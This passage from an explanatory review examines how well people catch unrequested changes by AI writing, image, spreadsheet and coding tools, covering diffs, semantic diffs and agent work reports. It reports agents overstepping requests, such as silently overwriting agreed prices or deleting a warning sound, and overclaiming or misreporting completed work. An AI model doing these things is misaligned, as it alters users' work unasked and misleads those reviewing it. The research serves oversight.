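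This inference goes further than the experiment allows. To act on the warning, a writer must know that AI can exaggerate, find the exaggeration in the paragraph, and care enough to fix it. The pop-up provided only the general knowledge that AI can exaggerate. It didn't point to any words, and it was the same whether or not the paragraph was exaggerated. Rensink's viewers were in a similar position when they knew that a picture would change but not where.

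The exaggeration may also be hard for a writer to see. It averages a few points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers measured it by having about ten strangers rate each paragraph. Writers already know what they think, so they may read a strongly worded sentence as a fair statement of their more moderate view.

The writers' reasons for their choices fit this possibility. Of those who preferred the AI version in the main experiment, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. People who had noticed the exaggeration and accepted it would be less likely to give that reason. The researchers also compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves. The impressions were less accurate with AI help, which suggests that the AI did not really express the writers' views better.

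The reranking result gives some support to the idea that writers accept the change, because they liked the paragraphs less when the exaggeration was reduced. However, they could have liked the added confidence and clarity that came with it without noticing the exaggeration itself.

A better test would show writers which phrases made them seem more extreme, or tell them how readers had rated their paragraph. If they still kept the text, they would be accepting the exaggeration. Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried a related approach in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. In their main study, 47 people wrote about a short story, and those who saw a complete AI answer wrote text that resembled it more closely. They then built an editor that showed writers, as they worked, how much their text overlapped with the AI's suggestions. It seemed to make people more aware of what they were reusing, but only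 four students tried it.

The best explanation probably depends on the kind of change. Someone might well accept a slightly stronger tone in return for clearer writing, but a lawyer is much less likely to knowingly accept an invented court case for that reason.

### A wrong angle that 12 of 13 people kept

Factual errors make it easier to tell the two explanations apart, because few people have a reason to want an error. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners writing audio descriptions, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. Each participant wrote one description from scratch and edited AI drafts for four other videos. Some drafts came from a simple instruction to describe the scene, and better ones came from a system that also followed professional guidelines and considered the dialogue and earlier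 scenes.

For a video about folding an origami fish, one of the better drafts included the instruction "turn the paper 45 degrees", but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. The editors did correct another mistake for the same video, where the draft described a horizontal fold as diagonal. For a neuroscience lesson, a draft gave the wrong location for a circle drawn on a diagram of a nerve cell, and only two of 15 editors changed that description at all.

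These people had the video in front of them, knew they were editing an AI draft, and had to make it accurate. The simplest explanation is that they didn't notice the errors. Some may have noticed errors and left them in, since they received $150 for taking part and no blind viewer was waiting for the result. But a wrong angle ruins a paper-folding instruction and takes only a moment to correct.

The participants kept about 93% of the better drafts and 67% of the others, by a measure that combines wording, timing and playback. The better drafts also saved time, taking about 14 minutes per video compared with about 31 for the others. Most of what people kept was presumably fine, so the remaining errors were among long stretches of text that people had no reason to stop and check.

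People were more likely to miss an omission when they edited a bad draft. Both drafts for a cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Fourteen of the 16 people who worked from scratch included it, as did five of the eight who edited the better draft, but only one of the six who edited the worse draft did. Do and colleagues point out that this last group had many other things to correct, which may have distracted them from what was missing. The groups are small, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that an obviously flawed draft makes people check everything more carefully.

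### Does it matter whether people know that AI wrote the text?

The writers and describers in these experiments all knew that they were working with AI text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) compared people who were told where their text came from with people who weren't. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to revise three scientific abstracts each. Some participants received the published, human-written abstracts, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same papers.

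Participants could consult extracts from the paper as they worked, and they could earn an extra $15 if reviewers accepted their version. The researchers measured how many single-character changes separated the edited abstract from the one they had supplied:

| Who wrote the abstract | Average changes, source not disclosed | Average changes, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 310 | 248 |
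| GPT-4o | 245 | 210 |

People who did not know the source edited the AI abstracts less than the human ones and found them easier to read. Learning that AI had written the text did not make them edit it more. Average editing fell from 245 to 210, although this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.176). For human abstracts, the drop was statistically significant. People may have edited these less when they knew the source because they were reluctant to interfere with another researcher's work.

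Like the pop-up warnings, a statement that AI wrote the text did little to increase editing. But the number of edits doesn't show how carefully participants checked, because someone can compare every sentence with the source and find nothing to correct. The researchers had not planted any errors. Reviewers accepted 77% of the edited AI abstracts when participants knew that AI had written them and 71% when they didn't. Participants who knew may have made slightly better edits, but the difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.081).

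Knowing the source did change how some people edited. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystrokes from 869 of these editing sessions. When people with at least a master's degree were told that AI had written the abstract, the share of their edits that restructured the text fell by about 16 percentage points, and the share that replaced words or phrases rose by about 19 points. People with less education showed no such shift. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the shift to a stigma against AI writing, but keystrokes alone can't show what the editors were thinking.

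The edits did not remove the typical differences between the two kinds of abstract. The AI abstracts still made it clearer who did what within a sentence, but connected one sentence to the next less well.

### People who do not know that AI was involved

The participants in Hazra's experiment who weren't told the source of the abstracts are the closest this research comes to users who don't realise a generative feature has been used. They still aren't very close, because many probably guessed what the experiment was about. Before showing them any abstracts, the researchers asked all of them whether they used AI for writing and what share of the other participants they thought did. When asked later, the people who had edited 198 of the 225 undisclosed AI abstracts said they could usually tell AI writing from human writing.

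The participants were also working on other people's abstracts, so they had no earlier version of their own to compare with the text. David Bernstein was revising his own draft and had no particular reason to think that the list of cases had grown. None of these experiments recreates his situation, which would require researchers to have people use a command that sounds like a correction on their own work, insert known changes that the people didn't request, and count how many they find before handing the work in.

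Readers are even less able to notice changes, because they usually have neither the original text nor any hint that AI changed it. In a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 802 readers each received 20 pence per round and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph. They believed that the writer would receive three times what they gave and could send some back. On average, they gave 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. In another experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI versions moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further towards the writer's position, on a scale from 0 to 100.

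Both effects were larger for paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions the most. Trust rose by 2.49 pence for those paragraphs, compared with 0.58 pence where AI had changed impressions little, and only the paragraphs with the largest changes were more persuasive than the writers' own. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so part of the advantage may come from better writing rather than from the misrepresentation itself.

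## Does marking each edit help users catch unwanted changes?

A diff shows the differences between two versions of a file, usually with deletions in red and insertions in green. Editors have long used such marks to show one person's changes to another. Marks on an AI edit can help users find the changes, whereas a general warning that AI can distort text doesn't show them where to look. Users still have to judge whether each change is right.

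### How a program finds the differences

A diff program looks for the smallest number of steps that would turn an old version of a text into a new one. In an example from *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), "Lets plan a trip too Paris." becomes "Let's plan a trip to Paris." The paper's program compares whole words using the Levenshtein distance, which counts each inserted, deleted or substituted word as one step and doesn't count unchanged words.

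The program fills in a table with the old words down the side and the new words along the top. Each cell holds the lowest cost of turning the old text up to that row into the new text up to that column. To fill a cell, the program:

1. takes the number above and adds 1, for deleting the old word;
2. takes the number to the left and adds 1, for inserting the new word;
3. takes the number diagonally up and to the left, and adds 1 if the two words differ or 0 if they match;
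4. writes down the smallest of the three results.

| | (start) | Let's | plan | a | trip | to | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Lets | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| plan | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| a | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| trip | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| too | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell shows a total distance of 2. The program then traces the lowest-distance route back to the start. The distance increases at "Lets" and at "too", so the program marks only those two substitutions.

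The distance measures changes in wording, which can differ greatly from changes in meaning. Changing "The drug may cause headaches" to "The drug will cause headaches" takes one substitution and turns a possibility into a certainty. Changing it to "Taking this medicine may give you a headache" takes seven steps, because the two sentences share only the word "may", but the claim stays nearly the same. A diff would cover the harmless version in red and green and mark a single word in the harmful one. If both kinds of edit appear on the same page, users are more likely to notice the harmless one.

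Some researchers therefore match passages by meaning instead of spelling. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on text revision, contrasts the two methods and notes that ordinary string matching highlights surface changes.

### InkSync

Laban and his co-authors built InkSync, an early text editor designed to let people inspect and verify AI edits. They first surveyed 64 professional workers in the United States, about 80% of whom used AI chatbots to edit documents. When a chatbot returned a new version, 86% said they worked parts of it into their own draft by hand, and 17% said they copied the whole thing (people could give more than one answer). About 60% used an outside source, such as a search engine, to check information the AI had introduced.

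InkSync prompts the AI model for a list of edits instead of a new draft. Each edit contains the exact words to replace, the replacement, the name of the tool that proposed it, and a flag for whether it adds new information. An edit can also include an instruction to offer the same replacement elsewhere. If the words to replace don't appear in the draft, the program discards the edit. Otherwise it shows the edit as a diff inside the document, and the draft doesn't change until the user accepts the edit.

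The researchers told the model to prefer small edits. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) gives some support for this choice. None of 28 AI rewrites of whole scientific papers passed its checks, because the rewrites changed cautious wording or presented planned work as finished. When the AI edited by paragraph instead, a judge checked 79 results and found all of them valid. This second result is less certain because the only judge was also an author.

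For edits that add information, InkSync has three stages:

1. **Warn.** If the flag is 1, the menu for accepting the edit also shows a warning that it contains unverified information.
2. **Verify.** The same menu gets a "Verify" button. Clicking it produces suggested web searches, and the user can then label the edit as verified, incorrect or uncertain.
3. **Audit.** A separate view highlights all the AI text that remains in the document, in yellow if it was flagged as new information and in grey if it wasn't. The author or somebody else can check it there.

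### Marked edits compared with a chat window

In the first of two studies, participants had five minutes to improve a sales email from an imaginary travel agency. They had to make it professional and add suggestions suited to a particular customer and destination. Fifty-five people took part, and the researchers analysed 52 of them because an outage had disrupted the other three sessions. Each person used three of six interfaces:

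| Interface | Language problems left, average | Personal suggestions, average | Emails | Minor factual errors | Major factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 | 34 | 9 | 3 |
| Chat with ordinary text replies | 12.8 | 4.3 | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| Automatic corrections | 7.0 | 1.5 | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Requests about a selected passage | 12.0 | 5.1 | 32 | 8 | 5 |
| Chat with marked edits | 11.6 | 5.5 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
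| All the marked-edit tools | 5.2 | 4.9 | 35 | 8 | 3 |

The most direct comparison is between the two chat interfaces. When edits were marked, people left slightly fewer language problems and added slightly more suggestions, but neither difference was statistically significant. They also edited faster and found the AI's suggestions easier to use.

Marking the edits did not make the emails more accurate. Both chat interfaces led to five major factual errors, and the version with marked edits led to 15 minor ones, compared with six for ordinary chat. Laban and colleagues don't report a test of that difference, and the emails made with all the tools together had few errors, so chance may explain part of it. People who used marked edits also added more suggestions, which created more opportunities for error. Still, a button that makes edits easy to accept also makes it easy to accept bad ones.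 The counts are minimums because the researchers checked only the possible errors that an AI model had found.

### What the warnings added

The second study had 35 participants and a similar task, with less familiar destinations (Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia). The researchers alternated between giving the AI its normal instructions and instructing it to add subtle factual errors. Participants edited one email without the Warn and Verify stages and another with them, then audited an email from the earlier tasks.

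| Average per editing session | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

With warnings, people kept out about 44% of the inaccurate edits, up from 23% without them. The number they accepted fell from 2.3 to 1.7, a reduction of about 26%, though the introduction to *Beyond the Chat* gives it as 44%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but more than half of the inaccurate edits still got into the emails.

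The introduction also credits the audit with finding up to 73% of inaccurate edits. That figure includes both the errors people rejected while editing with warnings and those an auditor caught afterwards. If people had also rejected 43.5% of the errors in those emails, the auditors would have found about half of the rest: (73 − 43.5) / 56.5 = 52%. A second look therefore seems useful, especially since the auditor's only job is to check.

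InkSync marked the edits in both editing tasks, so the experiment tested what warnings and searches add to marking. The result without warnings is only a rough guide to what marking does alone. People could see exactly what the AI wanted to insert, but they still accepted more than three quarters of the inaccurate edits. They probably didn't know whether a claim about Madagascar was true, and the green highlight only showed them where the edit was. Verifying a claim took 44 seconds on average, which would be slow for a page full of claims. In a typical session with warnings, people verified about two of the six suggestions.

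Two features of the study limit what it shows. The task without warnings appears to have come first for everyone, so participants may have become more suspicious with practice. They had also asked for travel suggestions, so most of the errors were bad answers to a request. Marking each edit could help more with unrequested changes, because a user who wanted only a grammar correction can reject a new sentence without knowing whether it is true.

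### When the model sets its own flag

The model that writes an edit also sets the flag that determines whether the user gets a warning. If it wrongly sets the flag to 0, the user sees the edit in red and green but gets no warning and no "Verify" button. The audit still highlights the accepted text, but in grey, the less urgent color. If the model wrongly sets the flag to 1, the user may waste a minute checking a harmless edit.

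The model flagged whether each edit added information. Laban and colleagues checked 200 edits by hand, half with each flag, and agreed with the model on 97.5% of them. The five disagreements were borderline cases, such as a change from "dream vacation" to "gastronomic adventure". This is good accuracy for detecting added information, but the model was instructed to use 0 for spelling corrections and for rephrasing a fact already in the document. A model could easily treat a change from "may" to "will" as rephrasing. Deleting "in most cases" adds no information, but it makes the claim broader.

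Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well AI models notice such changes. He planted one small change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "often" to "always". Four models then judged whether the new passage kept the meaning of the original. In one condition, the planted change was the only difference. In another, an AI model had also reworded everything except the altered sentence.

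The judges' rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points when the text around the change was also reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 12 of 73 passages when the change stood alone and 60 of 77 when the surrounding text was new. In one case, its output listed a "minor" shift from "often" to "always", but it still approved the passage. Adding a short checklist of items such as certainty, frequency and negation to the instructions cut its approvals to 1 of 78, but another model, Gemma, still approved 19 of 80.

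These judges were AI models, so the percentages don't directly measure how people would perform. The rewording may also have changed other claims, as it seemed to in 20 of the 24 passages Kaliutau reviewed. But a flag is more trustworthy when a model checks one small edit against a specific list than when it makes a general judgment about a rewritten page.

### Comments instead of replacements

An AI tool can also leave the text unchanged and attach its advice to the relevant words as comments. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared these comments with a chat window. Twenty-two university students each revised four essays in Microsoft Word, with eight minutes per essay. They used each interface once for local problems, such as grammar and word choice, and once for global ones, such as the structure of the argument.

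When students worked on local problems, they changed 6.8% of the document with comments and 22.5% with chat. They pasted about 35 words at a time with comments and about 199 with chat. One student who used chat described reading over the whole revised essay, then copying and pasting it. For global problems, the share of the document that changed didn't differ significantly between comments and chat, which makes sense because reorganising an argument requires broad changes.

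The students felt more in control with the comments but found the work harder, rating its mental demand at 81 out of 100, compared with 52 for chat. Lou and colleagues see the extra effort as useful because it made students think about each change. That is plausible, but they planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether comments helped students catch more of them. They also say the revisions were of similar quality but report no measure of it. The experiment clearly shows only that comments kept small revisions from growing into larger ones.

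### The closest test of marking itself

No published experiment seems to have given some people ordinary tracked changes and others an unmarked replacement, then counted how many unwanted edits each group caught. *AInimation* (Wu and Masson, 2026) comes closest. It compared an animated change from the old version to the new one with a finished result that appeared at once, without marks. In the animation, deleted letters faded out on red and added letters faded in on green.

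Sixteen people estimated how many words or objects the AI had removed and how many it had added in a particular area. The display lasted equally long with and without an animation, disappearing three seconds after the animation would have finished. For corrected text, the combined error of the two estimates averaged 1.88 with the animation and 7.75 without it. For edited pictures, it averaged 0.31 with the animation and 1.31 without it.

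The difference for text is large and fits the earlier research on change blindness, since the animation shows people where to look. However, the participants had only a few seconds and could not return to the original, while someone at a desk can take longer. Counting changes is also easier than judging them, and somebody might correctly report that one word changed without caring that the word was "may".

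In another part of the study, participants were more confident that the AI had followed an instruction when they saw the animation. Every response had followed the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attractive animation would also make people more confident in a wrong response.

### Marks in everyday editors

Laban and colleagues compared InkSync's audit with Track Changes in Microsoft Word and the version histories in Google Docs and Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents. The other tools show how a document developed and were designed mainly for following other people's edits, while InkSync's audit starts from the latest version and picks out the text that came from AI. They made the comparison in 2023, when they were still expecting AI suggestions to come to such editors, so it doesn't describe how Copilot in Word or Google's AI in Docs marks edits today.

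Grammarly attaches its corrections to particular words. According to Lou and colleagues, these corrections were mostly about grammar and spelling in 2025. They also describe Canvas, a writing space in ChatGPT where a user selects a passage and asks for suggestions. They found that neither tool could track changes over time, so someone who accepted a suggestion early might have trouble finding it later.

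Pasting from a chat window is the clearest case of replacing text without useful marks. Even with Track Changes on, Word generally marks a pasted passage as one large insertion and doesn't show which words differ. David Bernstein could have saved his draft before pasting and then used Word's Compare command, which marks the differences between two versions. The two false citations would have appeared as insertions, although he would still have had to read the marks.

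*Beyond Text Generation* (2022), by Hai Dang and colleagues, describes a prototype editor with a button that replaced a paragraph with an AI summary. People found it hard to see what had changed, and one noticed only that the paragraph was "suddenly" gone. In a second study, participants welcomed a version with more visual feedback. *PaperDebugger* (2025) presents an Overleaf add-on that shows each AI revision as a diff, which the writer can inspect before clicking to apply it.

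A user who isn't sure whether an editor marks AI edits can try the AI command on a copy of a paragraph with Track Changes on. If no marks appear, comparing saved versions is safer.

### Showing changes in a picture

Pictures need another kind of change display (any part of an interface that shows the user what an action altered). The simplest is a before-and-after view, which can show the two pictures side by side, in one frame with a sliding divider, or alternating in the same place. Alternating them without a pause should make a changed object easy to spot, as it did in the flicker experiment when the blank screens were removed. But if the AI has redrawn everything slightly, the whole picture will flicker, which may hide the change that matters.

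A difference map does the comparison for the user. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) gives a simple method:

1. The program resizes the edited picture to match the original.
2. At each pixel, it finds how far the red, green and blue values have moved, ignoring the direction.
3. It averages the three numbers and displays the result as a shade of grey, with brighter areas for larger differences.

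If a pixel goes from (200, 100, 50) to (170, 100, 80), the differences are 30, 0 and 30, and the average is 20. The program can also hide every difference below a chosen threshold.

The researchers tried these maps on edits by Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2. When they asked the tools to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi, the maps marked changes well beyond the bus because the tools had also altered textures, shadows, reflections or the viewpoint. Like the pixel-based benchmark scores, the maps don't distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. A slight shift of the whole scene can produce bright lines around every object, and a threshold high enough to hide those lines may also hide a new face.

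An outline of the regenerated area is easier to read, but it may be wrong. In tools such as Adobe Firefly and Canva's Magic Edit, the user can select an area, so the program could outline that selection, but this would only show where the user wanted a change. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that ordinary inpainting, in which a model fills a selected area, alters pixels across the whole picture. Putting the original pixels back outside the selection kept the differences inside it, so an outline is accurate if the software does this. With tools that take only a typed instruction, there may be no selection to outline.

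A display could also sort changes by whether the user asked for them. *What Changed?* (2025) describes a system in which an AI model finds the differences between two pictures and decides which ones fit the instruction. The system is designed to score image editors, and its judgements largely agreed with people's ratings of those editors. An app could show users the same information, but a model would then be judging the edits, much as InkSync's model does when it sets its flag.

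Apart from the animation by Wu and Masson, there seem to be no published tests of whether before-and-after views, difference maps or outlines help people catch unwanted changes. In a related study, *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026), twenty people edited pictures with AI and then reviewed a heat map laid over the result. The map helped them remember what they had done, but the study examined who deserved credit for each part, not whether anything had changed by mistake. The map's colours showed how much a person had worked on each area, so a brightly coloured region could contain pixels that had not visibly changed. The map also left out changes to light and contrast from a final step that blended the edits together.

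## How can changes be shown when there are too many to read?

Marking every edit helps only if there are few enough edits to read. An AI agent can change thousands of cells or lines of code in a single task, and few people would read that many red and green marks.

Suppose a shop keeps 5,000 orders in a spreadsheet, with quantities in column C and unit prices in column D. The owner asks an agent to put each order's total in column E. The agent fills E2 to E5001 with a formula that multiplies quantity by price. It also overwrites three unusually low prices with the standard price, although the owner had agreed the low prices with regular customers.

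A cell-by-cell diff of this sheet lists 5,003 changes. Reading them at one per second would take 83 minutes, and someone who checked 100 at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing any of the three altered prices. Checking the formula wouldn't reveal them either, because the formula is correct.

A semantic diff instead displays the rule or operation behind a set of changes, along with any changes that don't fit it:

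| Cells | Change |
|---|---|
| E2 to E5001 | 5,000 empty cells now contain quantity × price |
| D412 | 18.00 became 20.00 |
| D1987 | 17.50 became 20.00 |
| D3340 | 15.00 became 20.00 |

An ordinary program can produce this list without an AI model:

1. It compares the old file with the new one and finds every cell whose contents differ.
2. It rewrites each formula using relative positions. "=C2*D2" and "=C3*D3" look different, but both multiply the cell two columns to the left by the cell one column to the left.
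3. It combines neighbouring cells that have the same relative formula into one line.
4. It lists every other change separately.
5. It checks that the lines account for all the changes, which here means 5,000 + 3 = 5,003.

The last two steps matter most. A display that showed only the rule would omit the three prices, which is worse than making them hard to find.

Even a complete semantic diff doesn't show whether the rule suits every row, so the user still has to look at a few unusual ones. For example, if one customer's quantity is "2 boxes", the formula will return an error, and if another row is a refund, the total may need a minus sign.

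### Following a spreadsheet agent step by step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) proposed the semantic diff as a general way to present an agent's work in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. In their example, when a formula that looks up values in another table causes 500 changes, the user sees one formula with an explanation. They built PISTA, an AI agent for Excel, partly around this idea.

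The first, simpler prototype paused after each step and highlighted every cell it had changed. Eight people used it to plan orders for a food warehouse. They liked the pauses, but four said the highlighted values didn't show the logic behind them. They could click on a cell to see its formula, but this was impractical for a large range. Five hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps.

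PISTA works as follows:

1. It shows the planned actions and an editable list of assumptions, such as how to treat missing values.
2. It groups small operations into one step and pauses when it has changed data or formulas, or made a choice that affects later steps.
3. A side panel explains the step and shows the formula, the range it reads from and the cells it writes to.
4. The user can continue, ask a question or type a correction that applies only to that step.
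5. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA regenerates them in a new branch. It keeps the old branch, so the user can compare the two results.

Sixteen people, twelve graduate students and four financial analysts, then tried both PISTA and a baseline agent that made all its changes directly before summarising them. They did a different task with each. The tasks involved formulas and data cleaning, and each had five scored parts.

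| Average result | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per instruction | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The last two differences were statistically significant. PISTA users could describe what the agent had done in more detail, and their corrections were shorter because they didn't have to restate the whole task. They also reported more control over the agent. But they completed about the same share of the work correctly, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significant difference in the number of problems found, which includes problems the tool itself pointed out.

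Only six of the 16 participants used the formula display, the closest thing in PISTA to a semantic diff, while 15 used branching. Participants did say that seeing the formulas made checking manageable, but the experiment can't show how much the display contributed to the results.

### Is taking part better than reviewing afterwards?

Based on this experiment, Sabouri and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight of agents requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better ways of reviewing the finished work are not enough.

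The experiment doesn't test that claim directly, because the two groups saw different information and saw it at different times. PISTA users saw formulas, ranges and explanations during the work, while baseline users got a summary at the end. A fairer comparison would show everyone PISTA's displays, some people during the work and others afterwards, with the same options for making corrections.

Another concern is that participants trusted PISTA more, and one said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work. The researchers present this as a benefit of having watched each step. But people using PISTA still got nearly half of the task wrong, so less thorough checking was not clearly justified.

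Taking part also takes time, and the paper doesn't report how long people spent with each agent. The researchers designed the tasks to take no more than 15 minutes. If a longer job had 40 steps and each needed 30 seconds of attention, the user would spend 20 minutes on the pauses alone and have to stay nearby throughout.

Some evidence from programming favours closer involvement. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), 19 developers from one company used an agent in the code editor Cursor on 33 real programming issues. Those who gave the agent one part of an issue at a time succeeded with 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. However, the developers chose their own approach, and those who worked in parts also wrote more instructions and read more of the existing code. Dividing up the work may have helped because each result was small enough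 to review, in which case better ways of reviewing might also help.

Regular users seem reluctant to watch an agent work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day. They rarely monitored an agent while it ran, preferring to plan the work with it beforehand, give it small tasks and check the result. Two found that correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one of them usually stopped it and restarted with a better instruction.

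Taking part therefore looks useful when the work is short, unfamiliar or risky, but nobody has shown that it works better than a good display of the finished changes. A semantic diff can support either approach, since a program can produce one after each step or once at the end.

### A map of what changed in a program

In software, the change that matters may be a removed component or a new connection between two parts. A line-by-line diff shows the edited lines, but the reader has to work out the structure from them. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a visual diff that shows the structure directly.

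Rasoi draws a program as a map, with boxes for its parts and arrows for the connections between them. After an agent edits the program, Rasoi compares the new map with the previous one and colours what the edit added, modified or removed. It also shows the number of changes of each kind. The user can start with the whole system and its outside services, then zoom in to smaller parts.

Twelve developers used it for a week on their own projects, which ranged from a physics simulation to a mortgage platform. Nine were graduate students, and all twelve regularly used coding agents. The researchers asked them every day about their experience and interviewed them at the end.

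One participant asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The map's summary showed "-1", meaning something was gone, although the participant hadn't asked to remove anything. The agent had deleted a short sound that warned the app's users. Someone testing the new features could easily have missed this, because a missing sound causes no error message.

Another participant had asked for a portfolio website to be split into modules. Rasoi showed no new or deleted parts, even at the most detailed level, which made the participant suspicious before running the program. The program turned out to be broken. In a third case, an agent had extended a system for evaluating machine learning models but had not updated some of its loading and evaluation scripts. Training seemed to run normally, but the results hardly improved, and the map helped explain why.

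These cases show that a change display can help users notice when an agent has changed too little. If a user expects a large change, an almost unchanged map is a warning that the agent may not have made it. A long line diff can hide this problem, because hundreds of edited lines can make it look as though the agent has done the job.

Ten of the 12 participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the program, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent. That seems better than greater trust alone. Eight found it most helpful at particular moments, usually after a large edit, which suggests that reviewing finished work is still useful.

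The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that Rasoi catches more problems than an ordinary diff. The maps can also be wrong in a way users might not expect. Rasoi draws each map from a description of the program that the coding agent itself writes. Software then compares the old and new descriptions, but if the agent leaves a component out of the new one, the map can show a deletion that never happened. The map can also miss a real deletion. Sahni and colleagues don't report how often the maps matched the code.

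### Describing code changes in plain language

NaturalEdit, an add-on for the code editor VS Code, shows changes to code as changes to a written summary (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2026). An AI model summarises a piece of code, then marks how the summary would change if the model carried out the user's instruction. The user can correct these marks before the model edits the code. Afterwards, NaturalEdit shows an ordinary code diff next to a diff of the summary. Pointing at a phrase in the summary highlights the matching code.

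Twenty developers completed 95.0% of their tasks correctly with NaturalEdit and 81.7% with a simpler version that had a fixed summary and no links to the code. They took about 21 minutes with NaturalEdit and 19 with the simpler version, a difference that could be due to chance. The full version had several extra features, so the higher accuracy may not be due to the summary diff alone.

The researchers also asked two experts to rate the summary diffs. More detail made important changes harder to spot. The most detailed version in paragraph form scored 3.75 out of 5 for how well such changes stood out, the lowest of the six versions. Describing every small edit in words can therefore give users too much to read, as the 5,003 lines did.

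### When the agent summarises its own work

The shortest display is usually the agent's own summary of what it did. For the shop's spreadsheet, the summary might be "Added a total for all 5,000 orders," which is true but omits the change the owner most needs to know about.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports by coding agents against records of the real programming sessions they described. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Many of these claims were that a repair worked or the job was finished, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how often reports list the wrong changes.

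Some reports get the changes wrong. In a separate collection of claims that users had challenged, an agent wrote that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, but it had created four task files, so the total was 10. Another agent reported adding a new tooltip (a short explanation that appears when the user points at something) in seven places, but it had missed one of them. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and nearly six minutes of the agent's time.

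Other research gives a much lower figure because it measures something different. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes with a written description) and classed 1.7% of the descriptions as highly inconsistent with the code. They scored the descriptions using clues such as whether one that mentioned tests came with changes to test files. This method could not check every claim, and it found only about 55% of the clearly inconsistent descriptions in a sample the researchers labelled by hand.

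The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly inconsistent. In 45%, the main problem was a claim about changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22%, the description left out significant changes. Such an omission is especially likely to hide an unrequested change, because nothing in the description prompts the reader to look for it.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their code changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found only small differences between agents and human programmers. Agents' similarity scores were slightly higher for descriptions of a single saved change (0.72 compared with 0.68) and slightly lower for summaries of a whole pull request (0.86 compared with 0.88). But similarity scores can stay high despite serious errors, as they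 did for the documents that Laban and colleagues tested.

An agent's claim that it has checked everything deserves particular suspicion. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 AI models to review sets of files. In 68% of the runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed in its final answer to have completed the review or did not mention the unopened files. The agents were reading files rather than editing them, but a user might rely on the same sort of claim when an agent writes that it has checked every row.

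Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested agents on building other agents, compared the tested agents' final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but it makes sense to check claims of completion more carefully.

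### Do people read the summary or the diff?

The developers in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* generally preferred the diff. They reviewed it after 67% of the responses that changed code but read the agent's explanation after only 31%. They were working on short tasks with a researcher present, and most had never used this kind of agent before.

The more experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described more shortcuts. Some read every line of important code, but others skimmed the agent's summary, relied on test results or assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan. One checked whether the work matched the agent's stated reasons, which can't reveal a change the agent didn't mention. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews didn't measure how often anyone skipped the diff.

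Neither study covers ordinary office workers, who may not have a diff to read. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) describes a planned direct test of what helps reviewers. Groups would see the diff alone, the agent's full record of actions, or evidence extracted from that record, and the test would measure how often each group approves incorrect changes.

### Why a comparison of the files is stronger evidence

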